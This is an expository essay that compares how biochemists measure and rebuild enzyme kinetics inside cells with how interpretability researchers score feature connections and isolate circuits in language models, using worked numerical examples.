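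The light from the spot flickers as molecules drift in and out. The fewer molecules there are, the larger the flicker is relative to the average brightness, so the green flicker gives the concentration of one protein and the red flicker gives that of the other. Bound proteins enter and leave together, so the colours flicker in step. The size of this shared flicker gives the concentration of the complex. The method is called fluorescence cross-correlation spectroscopy.

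The measurement needs calibration because the two lasers' spots do not overlap perfectly and some green light leaks into the red detector. Sadaie and colleagues therefore measured a protein carrying both labels, to represent 100% binding, and two separate labels, to represent 0%. If those controls score 0.85 and 0.05 on a given day and a pair of proteins scores 0.45, halfway between them, then half of the protein is bound.

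Nobody can easily titrate a protein inside a living cell, but cells that receive a foreign gene make very different amounts of its protein. Sadaie and colleagues used this variation instead. For each pair they measured 16 to 36 cells, plotted the bound share against the concentration of the unbound partner, and fitted the ordinary occupancy curve. They obtained 22 values, and for seven of the pairs they found published test-tube values to compare:

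| Pair | Kd in cells (µM) | Kd in test tubes (µM) |
|---|---|---|
| Grb2–Shc, after a growth signal | 1.4 | 0.023 to 0.23 |
| Grb2–Sos1 | 1.7 | 0.001 to 21 |
| HRas–CRaf | 6.9 | 0.002 to 0.13 |
| HRas–BRaf | 3.1 | 0.001 |
| MEK1–ERK1 | 6.6 | 0.058 |
| MEK1–ERK2 | 11 | 0.046 to 1.5 |
| ERK2–RSK1 | 0.87 | 0.15 |

Binding was usually 10 to 100 times weaker in the cells, and for the Ras proteins it could be more than 1,000 times weaker. But the test-tube values are an unreliable standard. Those for Grb2 binding to Sos1 differ by a factor of about 20,000, and the in-cell value lies between them.

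Sadaie and colleagues attribute the weaker binding mainly to competition, since each labelled protein can also bind the cell's own unlabelled proteins. A rough calculation from their data suggests that competition could explain much of the gap for MEK1 and ERK1. A HeLa cell contains about 0.87 µM of its own MEK and 0.80 µM of ERK, counting both forms of each. If they all bind with the test-tube Kd of 0.058 µM, enough of them stay free to bind most of a small amount of added labelled protein. The apparent Kd is then about 1.1 µM, which is 19 times the test-tube value, but the measured Kd is six times this calculated value.

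Sadaie and colleagues tested this explanation only by simulation. When they added competitors to a computer model, the apparent Kd rose and the data points scattered widely around the fitted curve, as the measured points had. They did not remove a competitor from the cells, the way Vasta and colleagues removed ATP. Weak sticking to many other molecules, which Davis and Gruebele proposed for U1A, might produce similar results. Part of the gap may also come from the labels. An earlier group corrected for label faults such as bleaching and brought the in-cell values for another protein, Cdc42, close to the test-tube ones. Sadaie and colleagues concede that the same corrections might narrow their own gap.

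Competition would also help explain why *Protein-binding dynamics imaged in a living cell* reports small changes for TEM1 and BLIP in the same type of cell. Both proteins come from bacteria, so a human cell probably contains few molecules that evolved to bind them. This explanation is an inference, and the experiment measured how fast the proteins came together, not their Kd.

### Catalysis in a living cell

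In *Quantifying enzyme activity in living cells*, Zotter, Baeuerle and colleagues tracked the activity of the enzyme TEM1 in living cells in real time. Its apparent kcat/KM was lower than in the test tube and varied considerably from cell to cell. More surprisingly, apparent kcat/KM fell and apparent KM rose as the amount of enzyme in the cell increased, although neither constant depends on the amount of enzyme in the standard formula.

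Zotter and colleagues traced the effect to the substrate, which moved through the cell more slowly than they had expected. In their simulations, the enzyme then used up nearby substrate faster than more could arrive.

A simplified calculation shows why more enzyme makes this worse. Suppose an enzyme has a kcat/KM of 100,000 per molar per second, the average found by Bar-Even and colleagues, and the substrate around it is replenished at a rate of 0.1 per second. At 1 µM, the enzyme also removes substrate at 0.1 per second, so the nearby concentration settles at half the level elsewhere. An experimenter who assumes an even concentration will calculate a kcat/KM of 50,000. At 10 µM, the nearby concentration falls to an eleventh of the level elsewhere and the calculated kcat/KM falls to about 9,100, even though the enzyme's actual kcat/KM is still 100,000.

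Measuring KM and kcat separately requires varying the substrate. Castaño-Cerezo, Chamas and colleagues did this by genetic engineering in *Combining systems and synthetic biology for in vivo enzymology*. They gave yeast a pathway for making carotenoids, the pigments that colour carrots. They then built strains with different amounts of the enzyme that makes GGPP, the pathway's starting material. For each strain they measured the concentration of GGPP, the flux, and the amount of the next enzyme, phytoene synthase. By fitting the usual curve to these data, they obtained phytoene synthase's KM, Vmax and kcat inside the cell, which differed from the test-tube values. They also used the strains to obtain constants for two of three further enzymes, all hard to study in a test tube.

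Fitting a curve can recover kcat even when the substrate never saturates the enzyme, whereas taking the highest rate in any growth condition, as Davidi and colleagues did, gives too low a value. Bar-Even's average enzyme has a kcat of 10 per second, but its highest rate is only 5 per second if the substrate never rises above 0.1 mM. If researchers also know that the rate was 0.91 at 0.01 mM, they can calculate both kcat and KM correctly from the two points, at least when the measurements are free of error.

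A set of engineered strains covers only the few enzymes whose substrates it varies. The method also relies on an average concentration for the whole cell, but *Combining systems and synthetic biology for in vivo enzymology* describes the cell's interior as an uneven gel in which substrates may collect in some places. An enzyme may therefore be exposed to much more or much less substrate than the average.

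### Does an in-cell value belong to the molecule?

One way to test whether a measured constant describes the molecule alone is to change something that should not affect the molecule and see whether the value changes. The apparent KM of TEM1 changed when only the amount of enzyme changed, so it describes the enzyme and its supply of substrate together. Competition also changes an apparent Kd. Suppose a protein binds its partner with a Kd of 0.1 µM, and a competitor binds the same site equally tightly. The apparent Kd is 1.1 µM in a cell with 1 µM of free competitor and 0.2 µM in a cell with 0.1 µM. Someone who knows the test-tube constants and the free competitor concentration in each cell can predict both values, but a value measured in one cell will be wrong for the other.

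Sometimes a constant changes because the molecule itself has changed chemically. Sadaie and colleagues found that the Kd for Grb2 and Sos1 rose from 1.7 to 6.5 µM after they gave the cells a growth signal and a drug that preserves phosphate groups. It fell back to 2.1 µM when they also blocked MEK, the enzyme that activates ERK. This fits earlier evidence that ERK attaches phosphate groups to Sos1, which weakens its binding to Grb2.

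The best evidence that turnover numbers are stable comes from Heckmann and colleagues, who studied 21 evolved strains of *E. coli* that used their enzymes quite differently. On average, an enzyme's highest rate in any strain was 4.4 times its lowest, yet the highest rates agreed closely with those of Davidi and colleagues. In seven of eight strains lacking a particular gene, the enzyme isocitrate dehydrogenase had also mutated at the same position, but its highest rate did not differ significantly from Davidi's value.

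The agreement between the two in-cell sets is not perfect. Heckmann and colleagues calculated a 95% range for each of their values from the scatter in their protein and flux data. Only 42% of Davidi's values fell within these ranges, compared with 26% of the test-tube values. Many of the differences between the in-cell sets are therefore too large to be explained by the scatter in Heckmann's data, though errors in Davidi's values could account for some.

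In *Is the kinetome conserved?*, Palsson and Yurkovich (2022) argue from such results that turnover numbers are largely fixed and that cells adapt by changing how much of each enzyme they make. (Palsson also worked on the Heckmann study.) They cite an experiment that replaced *E. coli* genes for breaking down sugar with equivalents from other species, including humans and heat-loving microbes. Many of the bacteria evolved to use the foreign enzymes. The helpful mutations mostly changed how much of the enzyme the cell made, and were seldom in the part of the gene that specifies the protein.

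That is good evidence that laboratory evolution rarely alters the enzyme, but it does not show that an enzyme works at the same rate in different surroundings, such as in yeast. All of Heckmann's strains were *E. coli* growing fast on glucose at 37 °C, so their values are best read as properties of an enzyme in *E. coli*.

Other researchers already treat the values as constants within the species. *Proteome efficiency of metabolic pathways in Escherichia coli increases along the nutrient flow* uses Heckmann's measured values where they exist, then test-tube values, then values predicted by machine learning. For transporters with none of these, it assumes 65 reactions per second.

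### Predicting protein levels and predicting growth

A constant measured in cells is more useful if it predicts data that played no part in the measurement. Heckmann and colleagues tested in-cell turnover numbers this way, using two computer models of *E. coli* metabolism to predict enzyme amounts and comparing the predictions with measurements from bacteria grown in 12 media. Each model calculates the fluxes that give the fastest growth with a limited amount of protein, and the predicted amount of each enzyme is its flux divided by its turnover number. In both models and all 12 media, the in-cell turnover numbers gave smaller errors than the test-tube ones.

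*Machine learning applied to enzyme turnover numbers reveals protein structural correlates* had also reported, earlier, that in-cell values predicted protein levels better than test-tube values. But it used Davidi's in-cell values, which came partly from the same protein measurements used for the test, so some circularity was likely. The in-cell values still predicted better on a separate dataset. Heckmann's values avoid the circularity because they come from other bacteria, and they predicted the protein data about as well as Davidi's did. Chen and Nielsen found that their in-cell values also outperformed test-tube values at predicting protein levels in yeast.

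In-cell values may owe some of their advantage in Heckmann's test to being easier to extrapolate from, rather than to the measurements themselves. The team had values for 325 enzymes, but one of the models contains over 3,000 reactions, so machine learning had to supply most of the missing values. Compared with using a typical value for every missing enzyme, machine learning reduced the error by 38% when trained on in-cell values and by 10% when trained on test-tube values. This difference may arise because the in-cell values come from a few consistent experiments, while the test-tube values come from hundreds of publications.

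A harder test gave much worse results. *Data integration across conditions improves turnover number estimates and metabolic predictions* (Wendering, Arend and colleagues, 2023) used a model to predict how fast *E. coli* and yeast grow under particular conditions. The model capped the rate of each reaction at the measured amount of its enzyme multiplied by the turnover number. With database turnover numbers for yeast, adjusted by a standard procedure called GECKO, the predictions were 96 to 100% off, meaning the model predicted almost no growth. With in-cell values where available, the best prediction was still 93% off.

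These findings are compatible because the same mistake affects the two tests differently. Suppose growth requires ten enzymes, and a researcher has the right turnover number for nine of them but a value ten times too low for the tenth. The typical error in the predicted enzyme amounts is about twofold. But when the model predicts growth from measured amounts, the one wrong value limits the whole pathway, and the predicted growth is ten times too slow.

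The poor growth predictions may have come from the enzymes without an in-cell value, for which the model kept the database figure, rather than from the in-cell values. The caps that were too low probably belonged to those enzymes, because an in-cell value is an enzyme's highest observed rate and so is by definition high enough for every condition used to derive it.

### Correcting constants until the model grows

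Wendering and colleagues corrected the turnover numbers using data from many growth conditions at once. Their program, PRESTO, raises the values for selected enzymes to reduce the average error in predicted growth rate, with a penalty on the total correction. It only raises values because a turnover number is meant to be an upper limit. A limit that makes the observed growth impossible must be too low, but if the model predicts growth that is too fast, the enzymes may have been working below their limits.

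PRESTO improved the predictions, but they were still 69 to 98% off for yeast. For *E. coli*, they were 1 to 88% off, compared with 89 to 99% for GECKO. When Wendering and colleagues left out the measured amounts of each enzyme, Davidi's in-cell values predicted *E. coli* growth better than PRESTO's corrected values.

A corrected value also depends on the correction method and the data used. PRESTO and GECKO both adjust database values so that the model grows at a realistic rate, but their corrected values for the yeast enzymes that both changed were not significantly correlated (rank correlation 0.17). A model with hundreds of adjustable constants can evidently reach similar growth rates with many different sets of values.

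Allowing too many corrections made the results worse. For *E. coli*, Wendering and colleagues chose the penalty by testing the corrected values on conditions left out of the fitting, and with that penalty the program changed 73 turnover numbers. When they weakened the penalty until the program changed 204, the error on the left-out conditions became 2.7 times as large, because the extra corrections had fitted peculiarities of the conditions used for fitting.

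Wendering and colleagues also repeated the procedure on random subsets of the conditions. For yeast, corrections from 15 of the 27 conditions had correlations of at least 0.99 with those from the full set, but with only three conditions the correlation could drop to 0.11. They call the method robust, which is fair for yeast with enough data, but for *E. coli* some subsets of 15 of the 31 conditions gave a correlation as low as 0.15.

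### Reweighting a virtual weight

A virtual weight between two features also needs correcting if it is to reflect what happens on real text. The measures of effectiveness and helpfulness used by Turner and colleagues do this through the model's predictions, which takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues use a cheaper correction based only on when the two features are active. Their expected residual attribution, or ERA, is

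ERA = V × average of (source activation, counted as 0 wherever the target is inactive)

where V is the virtual weight and the average covers all the tokens in a dataset. It is the source's mean contribution to the target over the whole dataset, and tokens where the target is inactive add nothing to it. ERA treats all the other tokens alike, although features often respond to unrelated things when they are only slightly active. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer a target-weighted version, TWERA, in which tokens count for more when the target is strongly active:

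TWERA = V × average of (target activation × source activation) / average of (target activation)

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 tokens and the target feature has an activation of 2 on ten of them and 0 on the rest. Three earlier features are connected to it:

| Source | Virtual weight | When the source is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | At 5 on 20 tokens, never with the target | 0 | 0 |
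| B | 0.3 | At 4 on eight of the target's ten tokens | 0.0096 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.05 | At 40 on every token | 0.02 | 2 |

For source B, the average product is 8 × 2 × 4 / 1,000 = 0.064 and the target's average activation is 0.02. Their ratio is 3.2, and multiplying it by 0.3 gives 0.96. Source A has the largest virtual weight, but its corrected value is 0 because source A and the target are never active together.

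Most pairs of features in a large model must be like A and the target. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs, but 235 form only about 27,500. As a rough estimate, ten million tokens could therefore bring together at most about 275 billion different pairs, or 0.06% of the total. More than 99.9% of the virtual weights would do nothing anywhere in that text, and at least 94% would still be unused after a billion tokens. This happens because so few features are active at a time, and it would be true without any superposition. The estimate covers only direct connections between features on the same token, not the links that attention can make between tokens.

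Ameisen and colleagues illustrate TWERA with a feature in their 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no obvious relation to games. Ranking the connections by TWERA removed many of these and kept sensible ones, such as the one to a feature for ultimate frisbee. This is encouraging, but a connection that makes sense to a reader does not necessarily affect the model's output.

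TWERA can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Source C has the smallest virtual weight in the table but the highest score, because it is always strongly active. Ameisen and colleagues saw the same pattern in their data, where many extremely small virtual weights had a high TWERA. They add that the measure handles inhibition badly. Under the formula, tokens on which a source switches the target off add nothing to the score, because the target's activation there is zero.

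### Dependence on the dataset

Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that TWERA is sensitive to the text used to calculate it, because its values often differ greatly from the raw virtual weights. For example, if source B were active on only one of the target's ten tokens in another dataset, its TWERA would fall from 0.96 to 0.12, even though the network was unchanged. Their own method, WeightLens, avoids dataset averages but can describe only features that respond to single tokens.

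Biologists responded to a similar objection to in-cell turnover numbers by measuring again under different conditions. Interpretability researchers could similarly calculate TWERA separately on news, computer code and conversations, and check whether the important connections stay the same. They could also repeat Wendering and colleagues' test with random subsets to find out how much text is needed for the scores to stabilize.

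Some connections will certainly change, which is not necessarily a fault. Ameisen and colleagues also studied virtual weights within one kind of text, two-digit addition problems. They kept only features active on at least ten of 10,000 such problems, and most of the remaining connections made sense. Their result applies only to addition, much as a KM applies only at the stated acidity and temperature.

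The biologists, however, got stable values by taking the maximum. The rates of individual enzymes differed several-fold between Heckmann's strains, and an average would have depended on which strains the group included. TWERA is an average, so it gives little weight to a connection that matters only in rare contexts. Suppose a source is active only in text about chemistry, where its TWERA is 0.96. If chemistry accounts for a thousandth of the target's total activation in the full dataset, the overall TWERA is about 0.001.

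Taking a maximum over contexts might therefore suit rare but important circuits, though this is an inference from the two methods, not a result from either field. The simplest version would score a connection by its largest contribution on any single token, but it would probably work badly. If source A and the target were active together just once, A would contribute 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on that token and rank above B and C. Such coincidences are common in large datasets. Two unrelated features, each active on one token in a thousand, will both be active on about ten tokens in ten million.

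Enzymologists have less trouble with coincidences because each of their rates is an average over a huge number of enzyme molecules in a culture of cells, and they take the maximum of a few dozen such averages. The equivalent for a network would be to calculate TWERA within each kind of text and keep the highest result. The chemistry connection would score 0.96, and a single accidental overlap would have little effect as long as there was enough text of each kind.

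Even then, the maximum would mean something different from an enzyme's highest observed rate, which approaches a real limit, kcat. A feature's contribution has no such limit, so its maximum could keep growing as researchers added more kinds of text.

A less drastic option is to oversample rare cases while still including common ones. Golimblevskaia and colleagues do this in a companion method that describes features from examples. They group a feature's activations by strength and sample the smaller groups more heavily. If one group has 10,000 activations and another has 10, their rule gives the small group about a third of the sample instead of a thousandth.

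None of these methods can correct for text missing from the dataset. If the model uses a connection only on such text, the connection's TWERA is zero, however large its virtual weight.

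## Can the behaviour of the whole be rebuilt from its parts?

If biochemists understand a pathway's enzymes well enough, they should be able to calculate what the pathway does in a cell. This is a stricter test than checking the enzymes one at a time, because a missing enzyme or signal can make the calculation wrong even when every listed constant is right. When biochemists tried this for the breakdown of sugar in yeast, the calculated rates of about half the enzymes were within a factor of two of their rates in the cell. A second attempt twelve years later, with different assay conditions and two missing signals added, came much closer. Interpretability researchers can also rebuild a network's behaviour from its pieces, but some of the small circuits they find reach the right answer differently from the full network.

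### Yeast glycolysis from test-tube kinetics

Glycolysis is the series of reactions that breaks down glucose, in yeast without oxygen mainly to ethanol and carbon dioxide. Teusink, Passarge and colleagues (2000), in *Can yeast glycolysis be understood in terms of in vitro kinetics*, chose this pathway because biochemists had identified all its enzymes and could reliably measure both the flux through it and its intermediate molecules. They measured most of the enzymes' constants themselves, in the same yeast and under the same conditions. They did not adjust these constants to improve the fit, since doing so can often make even a wrong rate equation match the data.

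They broke open baker's yeast with glass beads and measured most of the enzymes in the diluted extract, without purifying them. They then gave glucose to intact cells of the same yeast and measured the fluxes and concentrations that a model would have to predict.

The model has one equation for each intermediate, which sets its rate of change equal to the rate at which enzymes make it minus the rate at which they use it up. For glucose 6-phosphate, for example,

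change per minute = rate of hexokinase − rate of isomerase − flow into side branches

Each rate depends on the current concentrations, through formulas like the one that uses kcat and KM. The computer starts from the measured concentrations and calculates how they change over time. If the model is right, the concentrations should settle close to the measured values.

The first version left out the side branches and never reached a steady state. The upper half of the pathway carried 0.48 moles of carbon per minute per litre of cell fluid and the lower half only 0.38, so fructose 1,6-bisphosphate (FBP), which lies between them, piled up without limit. Pyruvate decarboxylase, an enzyme near the end of the pathway, caused the mismatch. It needed 8 mM of pyruvate to carry the full flow, but without side branches, pyruvate belongs to a group of molecules whose total concentration was fixed at 4.3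 mM.

Adding branches to glycogen, trehalose, glycerol and succinate allowed this total to vary, and the model reached a steady state. The largest branch, to glycerol, takes only about 8% of the carbon. Leaving out a few minor reactions had therefore kept the model from settling, even though the enzyme constants were the same.

| | Measured in cells | Model with branches |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose used (mM per minute) | 108 | 88 |
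| Glucose 6-phosphate (mM) | 2.45 | 1.07 |
| FBP (mM) | 5.51 | 0.60 |
| Phosphoenolpyruvate (mM) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Pyruvate (mM) | 1.85 | 8.52 |
| NADH (mM) | 0.39 | 0.04 |

The predicted glucose consumption was only about 20% too low, but the predicted concentration of FBP was wrong by a factor of nine. Checking glucose consumption alone would have made the model look much better than it was. Teusink and colleagues had also tuned three parameters outside the main pathway to match the cells' ATP, glycerol production and acetaldehyde, so the model's agreement with those quantities doesn't count as a prediction.

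### Which enzymes were wrong?

To find the source of the errors, Teusink and colleagues put the measured concentrations into each enzyme's rate equation and calculated how much its maximal rate would have to change to give the measured flux. For half of the enzymes, the change was less than twofold. The factor was 1.1 for pyruvate kinase, and phosphoglycerate mutase needed no change. But pyruvate decarboxylase would have to be six times faster than in the test tube, and alcohol dehydrogenase nine times slower. Glyceraldehyde-3-phosphate dehydrogenase (GAPDH) would need a 23-fold increase if its forward and reverse rates changed together.

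Some of these apparent faults may come from the measured concentrations. Alcohol dehydrogenase would fit the data without any change if only 0.04 mM of NADH were available to it, a tenth of the measured total. The rest could be bound to proteins or inside mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing compartments. At 0.04 mM, GAPDH would need only a 1.4-fold increase. The model had predicted this concentration, which looked like one of its worst errors but may have been correct for free NADH.

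Other faults probably came from the constants. Nobody had measured how strongly aldolase is inhibited by one of its products, so the model used an earlier modeller's assumption. The published constants for GAPDH implied an equilibrium constant several times higher than the measured one. An unknown regulator might also speed up pyruvate decarboxylase in the cell. Teusink and colleagues concluded that no small set of errors could explain the mismatch, since nearly every enzyme needed some adjustment.

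### A medium that imitates the cell

The model did worse on yeast grown under other conditions. When researchers used maximal enzyme rates measured in such yeast, it often failed to reach a steady state, although the real cells did. Van Eunen, Kiewiet and colleagues (2012), including two of the original modellers, suspected in *Testing Biochemistry Revisited* that the causes were the assay conditions and some regulation missing from the model.

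Enzymologists usually measure each enzyme in the conditions that suit it best. *Measuring enzyme activities under standardized in vivo-like conditions for systems biology* (2010) instead proposed one medium for all yeast enzymes, based on published data and new measurements of the acidity and main dissolved elements of the cytosol, the fluid inside the cell. The medium consists mostly of potassium (300 mM) and glutamate (245 mM), with 50 mM phosphate, much smaller amounts of sodium, magnesium and calcium, and a pH of 6.8. Some enzymes had clearly different maximal rates in this medium. *Why in vivo may not equal in vitro* (2012) describes a similar medium for *E. coli*. The yeast medium contains nothing to imitate macromolecular crowding, so any improvement it brings must come from its salts and acidity.

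The missing regulation consisted of two signals. Trehalose 6-phosphate, a molecule from the trehalose branch, slows hexokinase near the start of the pathway by competing with glucose. FBP speeds up pyruvate kinase near the end. Teusink and colleagues had left out the FBP signal because their yeast contained enough FBP to keep pyruvate kinase almost fully active.

Trehalose 6-phosphate acts as a brake on hexokinase, the first enzyme of glycolysis. Yeast uses ATP in the first steps of glycolysis and produces more in the later ones. Because ATP drives the first steps, the upper half of the pathway can run faster than the lower half. In the slow-growing yeast that van Eunen and colleagues studied, trehalose 6-phosphate was at 2.2 mM. If its inhibition constant is 0.04 mM, the lower of their values, its competition with glucose multiplies hexokinase's KM for glucose by 1 + 2.2/0.04 = 56, from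 0.08 mM to about 4.5 mM.

They tested the repairs separately and together on this yeast:

| Maximal rates measured in | Signals included | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cytosol-like medium | Neither | FBP kept rising |
| Best medium for each enzyme | Both | FBP kept rising |
| Cytosol-like medium | Both | The model settled |
| Cytosol-like medium | Only the one to hexokinase | FBP hardly changed, but three later intermediates built up |

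Neither repair worked without the other. Each repair came with other changes, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate their effects. The rows with the cytosol-like medium also used new constants for GAPDH, including a KM for one of its substrates, NAD, about 30 times higher than the old one. The model without the signals also calculated the ATP level, whereas the new one fixed it at the measured value. Still, the results suggest that the original model had the wrong rates for some enzymes under the cell's conditions and lacked some connections between enzymes.

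The repaired model reached a steady state for yeast from slow-growing and fast-growing cultures, before and after four hours without nitrogen. In the fast-grown yeast, starvation reduced the measured flux by 16% and the model's by 14%. In the slow-grown yeast, the flux rose, and the model underestimated the rise. The model also reproduced most of the changes after a sudden supply of glucose, but its concentrations of two early intermediates were five times too low. Adjusting the flow into the side branches corrected those two but worsened the fit for fructose 1,6-bisphosphate (FBP).

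The modellers also had some choice over which constants to use. Yeast has two forms of hexokinase that respond differently to trehalose 6-phosphate, with inhibition constants of 0.2 and 0.04 mM. Nobody knew the proportions of the two forms in these cells, so van Eunen and colleagues used whichever value fitted each condition better. For GAPDH's main substrate, they measured a KM of 0.39 mM in one condition and about 1.7 mM in the other three, but used 0.39 mM for all four. They also fixed the side branches, and the two regulators that come from outside the pathway, at their measured levels. So the model is good evidence that these enzymes can produce the pathway's behaviour when the cell supplies the right amounts of ATP and regulators, but it does not explain how the cell maintains those amounts.

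### A pattern from two purified proteins

Biochemists can also rebuild a system physically, by mixing purified molecules and watching what happens. A well-known case is the Min system of *E. coli*, which helps the bacterium divide in the middle. Two of its proteins, MinD and MinE, move back and forth between the ends of the cell about once a minute. In *Spatial Regulators for Bacterial Cell Division Self-Organize into Surface Waves in Vitro*, Loose, Fischer-Friedrich and colleagues (2008) put the purified proteins on a flat artificial membrane and added ATP, and the proteins formed waves that travelled across it.

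The experiment showed that two proteins, a membrane and a source of energy are enough to make a moving pattern, even without the shape of a cell. Unlike Teusink and colleagues, the experimenters didn't need to know any rate equations, because they used the molecules themselves. But the waves were roughly ten times longer than the pattern in the bacterium. The parts were enough to produce the right kind of behaviour, but the difference in size must come from something about the cell or the flat membrane.

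### Putting a language model back together

A neural network is in one respect easier to rebuild than a biological pathway, because its file contains every connection. Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition splits the weights into rank-one pieces and a leftover, Δ, which add up exactly to the original weights, so switching everything on must restore the model. The informative test is to switch on only the pieces that the method scores as necessary for the given text.

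They report the results as the share of training compute recovered. A model's loss falls as it trains, so a higher loss corresponds to an earlier point in training. If the rebuilt model predicts only as well as the original did after 27% of its training compute, it has recovered 27%.

| What is switched on | Loss (nats) | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
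| Necessary pieces, with random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each piece scaled by its score | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

This measure is harsh, because loss falls very slowly late in training. Dropping Δ removes almost 18% of the compute but raises the loss by only 0.01 nats. Even in the last row, the typical probability of the correct token falls by only about a quarter, from 6.7% to 4.9%. The only comparison that Bushnaq and colleagues found was a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, which recovered 10% of the compute when it replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4. They warn that the two figures are comparable only if both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

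The third and fourth rows show a weakness in the scores. The model does better when the pieces with a score of 0 stay on at random strengths, averaging half, than when they are all off. Together, these pieces must contribute something, although a score of 0 is supposed to mean that it makes no difference whether a piece is on or off.

Removing parts chosen to do damage hurts the model far more than removing parts chosen at random. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the divergence from the original predictions is 0.83, and the model still writes text that is not entirely nonsense. The divergence reaches 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues call the decomposition "clearly not at all robust" at that point.

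They also compared their pieces with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. With the usual training methods, the pieces lost less accuracy than the transcoders for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when both were trained for the same goal, so it depends on the training as well as the kind of part.

### Circuits that work only when everything else is off

Rebuilding a single prediction takes far fewer pieces. On the text "< u , v", the small model of Bushnaq and colleagues gives a closing ">" a probability of 54.7%. They searched for the fewest pieces that would still predict it with everything else switched off, and found a circuit of 14. These pieces make sense, since they carry information about the opening bracket forward and then promote a closing one. But when an adversary could choose which of the other pieces to leave on, the circuit failed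 completely. When they searched for a circuit that could withstand such an adversary, the search kept 158 pieces.

The same happened with "The princess lost", after which the model predicts "her" with a probability of 58.6%:

| Pieces in the circuit | Probability of "her", all others off | Probability of "her", others chosen by an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 89.5% | Under 0.05% |
| 150 | 100% | 44.3% |

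The six-piece circuit is better at predicting "her" than the full model, and it also works for "The lady lost". One of its two paths carries forward the information that "princess" is female, and the other detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely to be predicted next. Someone who had tested the circuit only in isolation might conclude that the rest of the network just makes the prediction worse.

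Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six pieces promote "her" but don't suppress the parts of the network that promote other words. Suppose one circuit raises the score of "her" by 3, a second raises "his" by 6, and a third lowers "his" by 6. The network predicts "her" with only the first circuit on, and also with all three on. If only the third is missing, "his" wins 6 to 3. The full network therefore needs the third circuit, even though that circuit does nothing useful on its own. The brake on hexokinase plays a similar role in yeast, although this comparison is an inference. The brake adds nothing to the flow through the pathway, but intermediates pile up without it.

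A further test on the brackets shows that isolating a circuit can be misleading, because pieces that look essential in the full model can look superfluous in the circuit. Removing the second layer's attention output pieces from the full model on the token "v" cut the probability of ">" from 54.7% to 1.5%. Removing the same pieces from the larger circuit, with everything outside it switched off, left the probability at almost 100%.

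Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that this problem affects much published work on circuits, because researchers usually test a circuit by switching off everything outside it. Their own larger circuits are more trustworthy but still incomplete, as the fall from 58.6% to 44.3% indicates.

### A network built to be understood

Biochemists often begin with a system simpler than the one they care about. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did something similar by training transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes this as a straightforward way to rule out interference weights.

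They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a line. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. They froze every part outside the circuit at its average activation.

One circuit determines whether quoted text should close with a single or a double quotation mark, and it needs only nine connections. An early MLP layer produces one signal that indicates an opening quotation mark and another that indicates whether the mark is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

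Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head applies a threshold to the result. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens average 0.1, but two among 100 tokens average only 0.02, less than a single bracket among 20. This implies that the model will wrongly close long nested lists with one bracket, and Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete model, with nothing removed, makes this mistake. They also made it close a simple list with two brackets by putting stray opening brackets in an earlier comment.

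Deleting a circuit's parts while leaving the rest of the network intact severely harmed performance. Gao and colleagues therefore describe their circuits as sufficient and necessary. They add that freezing parts at their averages is an imperfect test of whether a circuit matches the model's computation.

Such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability. To learn about ordinary, dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected them with "bridges". Each bridge converts the activations at one point in the dense model into those of the sparse model, and vice versa. Runs that switch from one model to the other partway are trained to match the dense model's predictions.

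Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing a single signal in the sparse model and converting the change for the dense one. In the first test, the text opened with a double quotation mark. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. In the second test, they changed a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's output shifted in the expected direction, but less steeply. Both models had only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary. The edits show that the dense model has something corresponding to each signal, but not that it computes the signal in the same way.

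### Small circuits that the model does not use

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori trained sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than dense ones. But the search could also find circuits for behaviour that the model had never learned. Drori tested it on a meaningless task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and found a circuit of about 30 parts that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed only about 10 parts. This difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but a search that only described the model would not have found a circuit for the meaningless task.

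The circuits also differed internally from the full model. In one circuit for choosing a pronoun, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, whereas in the full model the same head attended strongly to the name. The circuit still worked because its value signals were strong only on names, so averaging over the whole sentence did little harm. In another circuit, a part that identified questions in isolation did not do so in the full model.

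Circuits could also fail where the full model succeeded. On sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that named one man and one woman, where a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the largest model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. The outcome depended on the search's random starting point, even among the 77 of 100 runs that Drori kept because they did well on the original sentences.

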